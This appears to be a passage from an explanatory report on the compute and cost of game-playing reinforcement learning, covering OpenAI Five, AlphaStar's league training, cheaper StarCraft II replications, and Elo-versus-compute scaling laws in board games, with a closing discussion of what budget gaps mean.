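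Finding the recipe therefore took at least five times as much computing as repeating it, and more counting the one-against-one program and other earlier work. According to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that the one-against-one victory in 2017 started the discussion about creating a for-profit company, which could more easily raise money for bigger computers.

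An outside group would pay somewhat more than Rerun's low cost, because OpenAI already had the code, the machines and people who knew the system, and Valve had helped it build a faster way to read the state of the game. Even with these advantages, the agents' skill declined at first because of an item called Divine Rapier, which passes to whoever picks it up when its owner dies. The original agent had encountered the item only late in training, when its heroes already shared all their rewards. Progress resumed when the developers banned the item. An outside group would have to find and solve such problems without OpenAI's experience.

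### Batch size and the quality of data

OpenAI tested whether the same training could run more slowly on fewer machines by varying the batch size and the number of machines supplying data during the early part of training. Rerun's batch was eight times as large as in the small test runs, but learning was only about 2.5 times as fast. The larger set-up therefore used about 3.2 times (8/2.5) as much computing to reach the same skill.

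By this measure, an eighth of the machines could have matched Rerun in about five months for less than a third of the cost. At the 2018 prices above, that is about $1 million, the most a small lab could afford. The estimate is optimistic because large batches helped more as the agents improved, and the developers suspect that the smaller system would have needed more than five months. They also did not adjust the learning rate separately for each batch size.

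Spending less on game generation can make training more expensive. In one set of tests, the developers used fewer machines to play games, so the optimizers had to reuse data. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the usual machines, the agent never became competent. Game-playing CPUs and forward-pass GPUs account for about 60% of the spending, so halving both reduces the hourly cost by about 30%. If training then takes twice as long, the whole run costs about 40% more.

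Training on old data is also harmful. At first, the game machines sent their data only at the end of a match, when the optimizers had already made thousands of adjustments, so what the network learned from it was often useless or damaging. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of play, and new parameters reached the games about once a minute. A delay of eight parameter versions, or a few minutes, slowed learning considerably. Slow connections would add to the delay, which makes Dota 2 training harder to spread over volunteers' home computers than the chess training that Leela Chess Zero distributed this way.

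### Limits of the result

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Neither side could use several items that let a player control more than one unit. Hand-written rules decided which equipment the heroes bought, in what order they improved their abilities and how they used the courier that delivers their purchases. The developers believe the agent could have learned these tasks too, but saw no need once it had reached superhuman strength.

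It is unclear how much computation training with the full set of heroes would have required. In a small test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but the test covered only the early stages of training. When OpenAI tried up to 25 heroes in the main project, play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks but did not reach professional level in time for the match against OG.

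In the broadest test, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days after that match. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had started. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

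## AlphaStar in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually played one against one. A player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have different units and need different strategies. As in Dota 2, players see enemy units only when their own are nearby.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at about 10²⁶ per step, in a game that lasts about ten minutes. In *StarCraft II* (Calderone, Keet and colleagues, 2017), agents trained with standard learning methods reached the level of a novice in small practice tasks but made no significant progress in the full game. AlphaStar succeeded by combining self-play with a league of specialised opponents and a large collection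 of human games.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

Many StarCraft strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that plays only against its latest version can cycle through them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of three unit types that each counter one of the others. Some strategies are also harder to learn than others, so a program may drop a good one before learning to play it well.

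In fictitious self-play, an older remedy, the program plays against all its earlier versions equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, this leads towards a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. But fictitious self-play wastes many games on old versions that the program already beats almost every time.

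AlphaStar's developers therefore weighted the choice of opponent. If x is the agent's chance of beating an earlier player, it meets that player with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Take p = 1 and three old players that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so they get 7%, 33% and 60% of the games. A second rule uses x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. The same three players then get 21%, 58% and 21%.

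### The league

DeepMind trained twelve agents at once. Each of the game's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were meant to play against people. DeepMind trained the main exploiters to find weaknesses in the main agents, and the league exploiters to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. It also regularly saved frozen copies of every agent as future opponents and called these copies players.

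| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and players they have forgotten how to beat | Current main agents, with some games against older versions if they win less than 20% | All past players |
| When they save a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating the whole league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
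| Return to the starting network | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

An exploiter may learn a single surprise attack that works only against the current main agent, so it does not have to be a good all-round player. The main agent then meets this attack in training and has to learn a defence, while the exploiter starts again and may find another attack. OpenAI Five had no such specialists among its training opponents.

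The league contained almost 900 players by the end. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents seem to have made real progress.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the three types of agent greatly increase the computation needed for training. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so three-quarters of the league's TPU time went to agents that DeepMind never intended to use outside training.

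### Starting from human games

Every agent began as a copy of a network that had learned to imitate human players. DeepMind trained this network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. With imitation alone, the network played better than 84% of ranked humans.

Human play continued to guide the agents during self-play in two ways. The first was a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from those of the imitation network. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If h(a) is the imitation network's probability for action a and p(a) is the agent's, one form of it is

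sum over all actions of h(a) × log(h(a) / p(a))

Suppose people choose ground and air units equally often. An agent that chooses ground units 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.51, using natural logarithms. At 99%, the divergence rises to 1.61. The agent can therefore favor some options more than people do, but the penalty becomes very large if it gives up a human option altogether.

The second was an extra reward for following a particular human strategy. In some games, the main agents received a summary of a strategy from a recorded game, including the first 20 units and buildings, and earned the reward by staying close to it.

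Both methods deal with the problem of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to build and control them well by chance over thousands of steps. The human games gave the agent examples of aircraft being used well.

According to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), about 20 million StarCraft II games are publicly available. Few other activities have such good records, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only fields with many human demonstrations.

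### The training budget

DeepMind trained each agent on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours = 405,504 TPU-hours

The number of operations depends on whether a "TPU" is a single chip or a board with four chips. A third-generation chip has a peak speed of about 123 trillion operations a second, and Google originally advertised 420 trillion for a board. At a third of peak speed, the two readings give

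single chips: 405,504 × 3,600 seconds × 123 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

boards: 405,504 × 3,600 seconds × 420 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

People cite both figures. In the online discussion *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Robi Rahman corrected the higher figure to the lower, arguing that the higher one came from confusing chips with boards.

The paper's description of the hardware supports the higher figure. Each agent used 16 devices with eight processing cores each to choose moves and another 128 cores for learning, for a total of 256 cores, or 32 devices. A third-generation chip has two cores, so each device is a four-chip board. On this reading, the league used about 1.6 million chip-hours and 2,300 PFLOP/s-days, more than twice the rough total of 1,000 for OpenAI Five's GPUs. Both totals include the processors that chose the moves.

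AlphaStar's final run used CPUs to run the game, in addition to TPUs. Each agent played 16,000 games at once on about 4,200 processor cores, so the league's 12 agents needed 50,400 cores, or 53 million core-hours over the 44 days. At one cent per CPU-hour, the 2018 price used for OpenAI Five, those core-hours would have cost about $0.5 million. The TPUs would add $2.6 million at $6.50 per board-hour, the price of the slower second generation. The final run would therefore have cost an outsider at least $3 million, about as much as OpenAI's Rerun. A small lab with $1 million could not have paid for it, but a well-funded group easily could.

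### Results against human players

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had opted in to the experiment. It saw the map through a movable camera, as humans do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. All three main agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of active European players. AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% after 27 days of league training, and the remaining 17 days brought it into the top 0.15%.

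An earlier version had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each in December 2018. But it could see the map without having to move a camera and acted under looser speed limits, and TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that had to use a camera then lost to MaNa.

The anonymous games did not test whether people could find a weakness and keep using it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, examined the published recordings and found Grandmasters who won easily with unusual strategies, including the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive towers. They also found that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. The league had left weaknesses that people could find, even though it included nine exploiters.

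### Which parts mattered

DeepMind tested AlphaStar's components in a simpler setting, with Protoss against Protoss on one map. These tests stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take the full system a little over two days at its 50,000 steps a second, about a twentieth of the real run.

The effect of human data was very large. The table includes two of the game's built-in opponents for comparison.

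| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human plans to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the "very easy" opponent. Self-play starting from the imitation network added only 84 points to imitation alone. With a penalty for departing from human play, the gain was 464 points.

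DeepMind concluded that even a strong league would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. A run much longer than the two-day test might have found them, but at the scale DeepMind tried, computing alone did not replace the exploration provided by human games.

In the tests of opponent choice, plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, almost as much as the 1,540 of an agent that divided its games equally between self-play and a weighted choice of earlier players. But the plain self-play agent forgot more. It won on average only 46% of its games against the past version that gave it the most trouble, compared with 71% for the mixed agent. Agents that played only earlier versions forgot little, but they learned slowly, reaching 1,143 Elo when they met all versions equally often and 1,273 with the weighted choice.

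Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These gains are smaller than they look because the paper's Elo formula uses e (about 2.72) instead of the usual 10, so the total gain of 284 points means a 67% chance of winning, not 84%. If each agent had its own allowance of 10 billion steps, the larger leagues also used several times as much computing, and a main agent given that extra computing without exploiters might also have improved. Later work on Stratego and Generals.io suggests that some games with hidden information may not need a league.

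### Smaller teams in the same game

Several teams tried to match AlphaStar with less hardware. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai, and *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes one from Tencent. Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, later built ROA-Star. The table compares the resources used for one main agent in each system.

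| | AlphaStar | SCC | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in human matches | All three | Terran | Zerg | Protoss |
| Games played at once | 16,000 | 1,000 | 2,240 | 2,400 |
| Steps learned per second | 50,000 | 800 | 6,720 | 11,000 |

SCC learned from about a sixtieth as many steps per second as AlphaStar. Its developers concentrated on one race and one map, and their network had 49 million parameters instead of 139 million. They also started some exploiters from the current main agent, so the exploiters did not have to catch up from the imitation network each time. After 58 days of training, SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. All its matches against people were Terran against Terran on the training map, and it did not use a camera. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of GPUs, so we cannot estimate the cost in dollars.

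SCC also needed few human games. With the same training settings, imitation networks trained on 4,638 recordings and on 105,034 both reached a peak win rate of just over 70% against the "elite" opponent. The full collection helped only when the developers also used larger batches. A smaller field with a few thousand good records might therefore have enough to start from, although SCC's developers used a network design they had refined through many experiments.

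Tencent's first attempt shows that simply scaling down AlphaStar's league can fail. Han and colleagues reproduced the league with a thirtieth of AlphaStar's learning speed, and in several attempts the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. AlphaStar's exploiters could restart from the imitation network and become competitive again in a day or two. The same number of steps would have taken Tencent more than ten days, and exploiters trained for less time were too weak for the main agent to learn anything from.

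TStarBot-X's developers used more human knowledge to make up for having less computation. They trained separate exploiters on recordings of particular strategies and let many exploiters continue from earlier versions instead of restarting. They also wrote rules for a few decisions, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. The final agent won all 24 games against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

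TStarBot-X used 144 V100 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores for 57 days, or about 197,000 GPU-hours. At 30% utilization, that is 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighth of AlphaStar's total. The hardware would have cost about $490,000 at the 2018 prices used for OpenAI Five. The real price was probably higher, because V100s were expensive and DeepMind's cheaper CPUs were ones the cloud provider could reclaim at any time. Four comparison runs of a week each on the same machines would add about 50% to the cost. The whole project would have taken most or all of a small lab's $1 million budget.

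ROA-Star was a stronger player but reduced computing less. Huang and colleagues gave exploiters specific strategies to try and rewarded agents for scouting. ROA-Star won 35 games and lost 30 in repeated play against four Protoss professionals, one of whom was ranked second in the world among Protoss players. Its developers claim to have used orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar. But each agent had 64 V100s, with about 60% of the peak speed of the 32 TPU boards used for each AlphaStar agent, and slightly more CPU cores. Any larger reduction must have come from training fewer agents or training them for less time.

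Less is known about DI-star, an open-source agent from the Chinese AI company SenseTime. SenseTime (2022) announced that DI-star had reached the level of top professionals after five weeks and 100 million games, but gave no match scores or hardware figures. TStarBot-X played 26 million games in 57 days, so DI-star played more than six times as many per day. If each DI-star game took as much processor time as a TStarBot-X game, DI-star would have needed about 85,000 CPU cores, which would make it a large industrial project.

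Agents within an individual's $10,000 budget have been much weaker. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes one trained on a home computer with a single GPU. It could compete with the game's built-in opponents but played far worse than the large systems. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* (2022) reduces the number of choices about tenfold by combining actions into sequences taken from expert games.

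Language models, which already contain human knowledge, offer another approach that needs little additional computing. The agents in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) needed about six hours of additional training on four H100 GPUs, or about 24 GPU-hours. However, they chose from about 60 simplified commands, and ordinary code carried out orders such as "attack". In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, won 65% of its games in a test against built-in opponents below "elite" level. AlphaStar's imitation network beat the "elite" opponent in 96% of games before self-play began.

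## How playing strength grows with compute

It is hard to tell from the famous self-play systems how strong they would have been with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, because their developers rarely repeated a full run with less. Other researchers have measured the effect of compute directly by training hundreds of small agents on simple board games with different amounts of it. In these experiments, the Elo rating rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute grows tenfold, the kind of regular relation that researchers call a scaling law.

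### Hex on seven board sizes

Hex is a two-player game in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board. The first to connect their own two sides wins, and draws are impossible. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because its difficulty changes with board size and its rules are simple enough to run on a graphics card along with the network.

The experiment used the AlphaZero algorithm to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training time varied too. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each one play 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board size. The strongest snapshots matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Perfect play is rated zero, so every other rating measures how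 far an agent is from it.

For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. With little compute, the agents play no better than at random, and adding more makes no difference at first. The rating then climbs by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the agents reach perfect play.

Perfect play became about seven times as expensive with each step in board size. The fitted curve loses 430 points per step and gains 510 per tenfold increase in compute, so making up for one step takes

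10^(430/510) ≈ 7 times as much compute

The six steps from the smallest board to the largest give a combined factor of about 120,000. The compute needed for the first improvement over random play grew more slowly, by a factor of four per step according to Jones, although the published parameters imply about two.

Ratings rose smoothly with compute, without the sudden jumps that might have followed if a network had discovered some key idea. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and each board size added to the fit made the predictions more accurate. A group that can build an easy version of its problem could therefore use small runs to estimate how much compute the hard version will need.

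The study used about 500 GPU-hours for training and 100 for matches, all on gaming graphics cards. At $1.56 per GPU-hour, the 2018 price used for OpenAI Five, the total would be less than $1,000. The fastest agent reached near-perfect play on the 9 × 9 board in about three hours on one card.

### From ratings to odds

A constant Elo gain per tenfold compute has a simple meaning in terms of games won, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out. Let b be the number of points gained per tenfold increase. If two agents trained with compute C₁ and C₂, their ratings differ by

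d = b × log₁₀(C₁/C₂)

By the Elo formula, a lead of d points gives the stronger agent odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Substituting for d gives

odds = 10^((b/400) × log₁₀(C₁/C₂)) = (C₁/C₂)^(b/400)

Against a fixed opponent, an agent's odds of winning therefore grow as C^(b/400).

The Hex slope of 500 gives an exponent of 1.25. An agent with twice its opponent's compute has odds of 2^1.25, or about 2.4 to 1, and wins 70% of the games. The odds rise to about 18 to 1 with ten times the compute and 316 to 1 with a hundred times. These figures hold only while both agents are still improving with compute. If both already play perfectly, the extra compute gives no advantage.

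As a rough summary, Jones says that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same win rate occurs in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. One possible explanation is that training gives each agent a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the agent with the best single strategy wins. Jones thinks the matching win rates may be a coincidence.

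The toy game corresponds to a slope of exactly 400 Elo. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that this holds for any task on which a system makes independent attempts and keeps the best. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The odds that the first side wins are therefore n to m, and the rating difference is 400 × log₁₀(n/m), however the quality of the attempts varies. A slope above 400 means that extra compute raises the rating more than it would if the system just made more random attempts. Hex has a slope above 400, but the next two games have slopes well below it.

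### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on two board games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and each turn ends with the player rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros used networks with layers of 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each set-up six times. They then calculated ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

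When they trained every network until it had almost stopped improving, the odds of winning grew with the number of parameters N as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. When they selected the best agent at each level of training compute C, the odds grew as C^0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. They counted only the compute used to generate games, because the networks made about 2,000 evaluations during play for every learning pass.

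The table shows the share of games that the agent with more compute should win at each slope.

| | Elo per tenfold compute | Twice the compute | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Independent attempts | 400 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% | 93% |

The slope matters a lot to anyone with a small budget. To win three games out of four, an agent needs about 2.4 times its opponent's compute in Hex but more than seven times in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros do not know why the slopes differ. The cause may be the games, or it may be the networks, because Jones varied both the number of layers and their width, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. They also left most settings at the defaults of a public software package, and better settings might change the exponents.

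Together, the two relations determine the best network size for a given budget. Along the line of best agents, N^0.88 and C^0.55 describe the same growth in strength, so

N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62

With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions. Training should stop long before the network stops improving, because a larger network would make better use of the remaining compute.

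Neumann and Gros estimate that, if the same rule holds for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger for the same training compute with networks up to a hundred times larger. They mention as a possible sign of this that ratings barely rose during the long final stretch of both training runs. The estimate is speculative because it applies a rule from Connect Four and Pentago to much larger games and a different type of network. A smaller network also has an advantage in matches because it can examine more positions in the same time.

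### Training time and thinking time

An agent can also become stronger after training if it searches longer before each move. Jones tested this on the 9 × 9 Hex board by letting trained agents search between 1 and 512 positions per move, instead of the usual 64. Every tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. For example, an agent that searches 30 positions per move should match one that searches 450 but had a tenth of the training compute.

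By the same figures, a tenfold increase in search adds about 500/log₁₀(15), or 425 Elo points, but the gain from longer searches eventually levels off for any one network. More training can also no longer replace search once the better-trained agent evaluates only one position per move, since it has no search left to cut.

Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and suggests a reason why it does. A search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all the positions that may arise. But a developer pays for training once and for search at every move. A group that needs only a few decisions could therefore save money by training less and searching longer, while a company that serves millions of users has more reason to train longer.

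Late in training, searching more per move can improve a chess agent much more than further training does. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an agent that learned by self-play on limited hardware. A late version had a rating of about 2,330 when it searched 64 times per move and 2,710 when it searched 400 times. That is a gain of 380 points for about six times as much search, although each rating rests on only 100 games and the two tests used opponents of different strength. Over 9.2 hours of further training, in which the agent's rating was measured 28 times, the average was only three points higher in the second half than in the first.

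The best network size also depends on how much computation is allowed per move. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents the same amount of computation per move, so larger networks ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size only up to a point, and the best size was generally larger when the agents had more computation.

Language-model agents also get diminishing returns from extra computation while working on a problem. Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) to work on open-ended programming and research problems. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400 on average across the problems, so several fresh attempts would have used the tokens better than one longer attempt.

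### Common and rare positions

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the cause of these power laws in how often each position occurs. Zipf's law is a pattern best known from language, where the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. More generally, the frequency of the item with rank n is proportional to

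1 / n^α

In AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions followed this pattern with α between about 0.8 and 1.0.

The pattern comes from the way games branch. Suppose every position offers seven moves and the players choose at random. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the 7 positions after one move occurs in a seventh of the games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in a forty-ninth. These 49 positions rank 9th to 57th by frequency, so their frequency is roughly 1 divided by their rank. In a real game, the rules and the players' preferences smooth out these steps in frequency.

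One theory of language models connects such frequencies to scaling laws. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of its capacity. A larger network learns more skills, but each additional one is needed less often and so improves the average result by less.

AlphaZero's behaviour partly fits this theory. The agents evaluated the most frequent positions most accurately, even though these were mainly openings, which take a conventional solver the longest to work out. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the agents chose their moves in matches, the exponents for position frequency and network size changed together. But accuracy fell gradually from common to rare positions, whereas the theory predicts a sharp drop. Neumann and Gros also stress that no complete theory yet connects position frequencies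 to Elo ratings.

### Games in which larger networks play worse

The law did not hold in checkers or in Oware, a traditional board game in which players capture seeds. In both games, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros think the cause is how these games end. Players of checkers and Oware remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions are among the most common in training, but they matter little because even a simple search can find the right move. The largest Oware networks evaluated endings better than smaller networks but were worse at openings. One of them learned the openings and then partly forgot them.

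The proposed explanation is that the value of an ending hardly changes during training, while the value of an opening changes as the players improve. A network's knowledge of endings therefore stays correct, while its knowledge of openings is easier to lose. The evidence is incomplete, because removing all late positions from the training data does not solve the problem and the pattern is harder to see in checkers.

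In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros suspected that the form of the input caused the trouble, because their Oware networks received whole numbers instead of the zeros and ones used for the other games. A toy game with decimal inputs caused similar trouble, which disappeared when the researchers restored AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network must beat the current one before replacing it. Both explanations could be right.

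The best Oware agents still followed a scaling law, but its exponent was only 0.37, or about 150 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, an agent with a hundred times its opponent's compute would win only 85% of games. The training failures make these estimates uncertain. They also show that a small group risks paying more for a larger network that plays worse, and may have to pay for several runs to find out.

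### A test of predictions

The most careful recent test of a scaling law used single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind on the space shooter Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax. The agents had no opponents, so this was not self-play, but the researchers still rated them with a version of Elo. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 levels and treated each level as a match between two agents, won by the one with the higher score.

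Ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax, close to the 220 in Connect Four and Pentago. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the games and the training method were different.

The researchers fitted their law to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and then tested it on larger ones. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted ratings were within 45 points of the best results. At 10¹⁹, they were about 80 points too high in both games. The real curve may bend slightly, or the researchers may have missed the best settings at that scale, where they had enough compute for only one configuration per game. Game scores were much harder to predict than Elo ratings.

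Zheng and colleagues also found a temporary reversal in Craftax. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. In between, the agents had learned to enter a dungeon, which brought more reward, and had stopped fighting the enemies outside. The researchers suspect that replacing one skill with another does not need extra capacity, so the smaller network gained from the extra play that the same compute allowed. They doubt that one law holds for every environment.

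### Small games and related opponents

All the self-play laws above come from small board games with exact rules and simulators that take almost no compute to run. Perfect play on the 9 × 9 Hex board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP according to the fitted curve, about 600,000 times less than the estimated 10²² for AlphaZero's chess run. For games with hidden information, such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the developers' small tests covered only early training. These experiments also don't show what happens when the simulator is wrong. More training could then make an agent better at exploiting the simulator's errors.

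Another weakness of the ratings is that they come mostly from games between agents that learned in the same way and may share blind spots. Jones checked this by having every agent play up to 64,000 games against a single top agent. The results were noisier, but the curve had the same shape and a slope of 600 instead of 510. Neumann and Gros built Connect Four opponents by adding different amounts of randomness to a perfect solver. Against these opponents, the exponent for network size was almost the same as before.

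Strength gains measured in self-play can be checked only where strong outside opponents exist. In chess, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* concludes that testing an engine against its own versions inflates the differences between them, and it estimates the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 at both 379 and 631 points. AlphaStar's losses to Grandmasters who used unusual strategies show the problem even more clearly.

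Historical records provide some independent support. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) compares performance with computing power in five fields. Elo again rises steadily as compute multiplies in its data on chess and Go programs. These programs used various methods, so the relation does not seem to depend on AlphaZero, but the records lack the controls of an experiment.

### What a budget gap is worth

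If everyone pays the same price for compute, a small lab with $1 million can buy a hundred times as much as an individual with $10,000, and a well-funded group with $100 million can buy a hundred times as much as the small lab. Each hundredfold increase adds 1,000 Elo points at the Hex slope and 440 at the Connect Four slope. In Hex, it is also more than enough to reach perfect play on a board two sizes larger.

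Whether such a gap lasts depends on how one measures ability, according to Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a low-budget developer, whose spending stays the same. The low-budget developer still makes progress, because chips and algorithms improve for everyone. If both start with compute C₀, then after t years the low-budget developer has the equivalent of s^t × C₀ and the leader has f^t × C₀, where f is greater than s and both are greater than 1. If P(C) is the ability that compute C buys, the gap between them is

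P(f^t × C₀) − P(s^t × C₀)

If ability is measured on a scale with an upper limit, and more compute never reduces ability, the low-budget developer always catches up, because both developers approach the same limit and the gap between them shrinks to zero.

For a measure without a limit, the result depends on how fast it grows. If P is log C, as Elo is apart from a constant factor, the gap is t × (log f − log s), which grows every year. If P is log log C, the gap settles at log(log f / log s). For example, if the low-budget developer's compute triples every year and the leader's grows ninefold, log f is twice log s and the gap stays close to log 2 for ever. The gap closes only if ability grows more slowly than log log C. (The proof assumes that the growth is fairly regular.)

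A measure proportional to log log C grows extremely slowly, rising as much between 10¹² and 10²⁴ FLOP as between 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸. Elo in the board-game experiments rises far faster, so the leader's rating advantage should last as long as the scaling law holds.

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, chess programs passed the best human rating in 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2,902 exceeded Garry Kasparov's 2,851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8 plays at about 3,400 under tournament conditions and would still reach about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997. The slower version would lose heavily to the faster one but would still be stronger than any human.

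The next table extends this example under two assumptions: one engine always has a hundred times the compute of the other, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 rating points. The human champion is rated 2,850.

| | Ratings | Score of larger engine against smaller | Smaller engine against champion | Larger engine against champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000 and 3,400 | 91% | 70% | 96% |
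| Both have 10 times more compute | 3,200 and 3,600 | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| Both have 100 times more compute | 3,400 and 3,800 | 91% | 96% | 99.6% |

The engines stay 400 points apart, and the larger one keeps winning their games. But the difference between their results against the human champion falls from 26 percentage points to 4. If the larger engine's compute grew faster than the smaller one's, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, its Elo lead would widen, but the difference in results against the champion would still eventually disappear.

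Elo in chess probably has a limit too. The game has a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists, and strong engines draw most of their games against one another. In more than 110,000 test games, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* found that Stockfish could beat an opponent at the level of a top human by searching fewer than 100,000 positions per move. The gain from each further doubling shrank almost to zero. This test varied thinking time rather than training, but it suggests that Elo does not keep rising by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

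The choice of measure can matter just as much outside games. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two programmers who use AI. One wants it to succeed more often at tasks of a fixed length, where the success rate cannot exceed 100%, while the other wants it to complete ever longer tasks and so may still find larger models worth paying for.

Some dangerous abilities resemble a win rate against humans, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a certain threshold. The researchers give automating a phishing campaign as an example. For these abilities, denying a developer compute only delays the developer. Other dangers depend on an opponent who also improves, such as a defender who repairs software faster than an attacker can find its flaws. In these cases, and in any contest that only the best competitor wins, a small lead can still be decisive even if both sides are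 near a limit.

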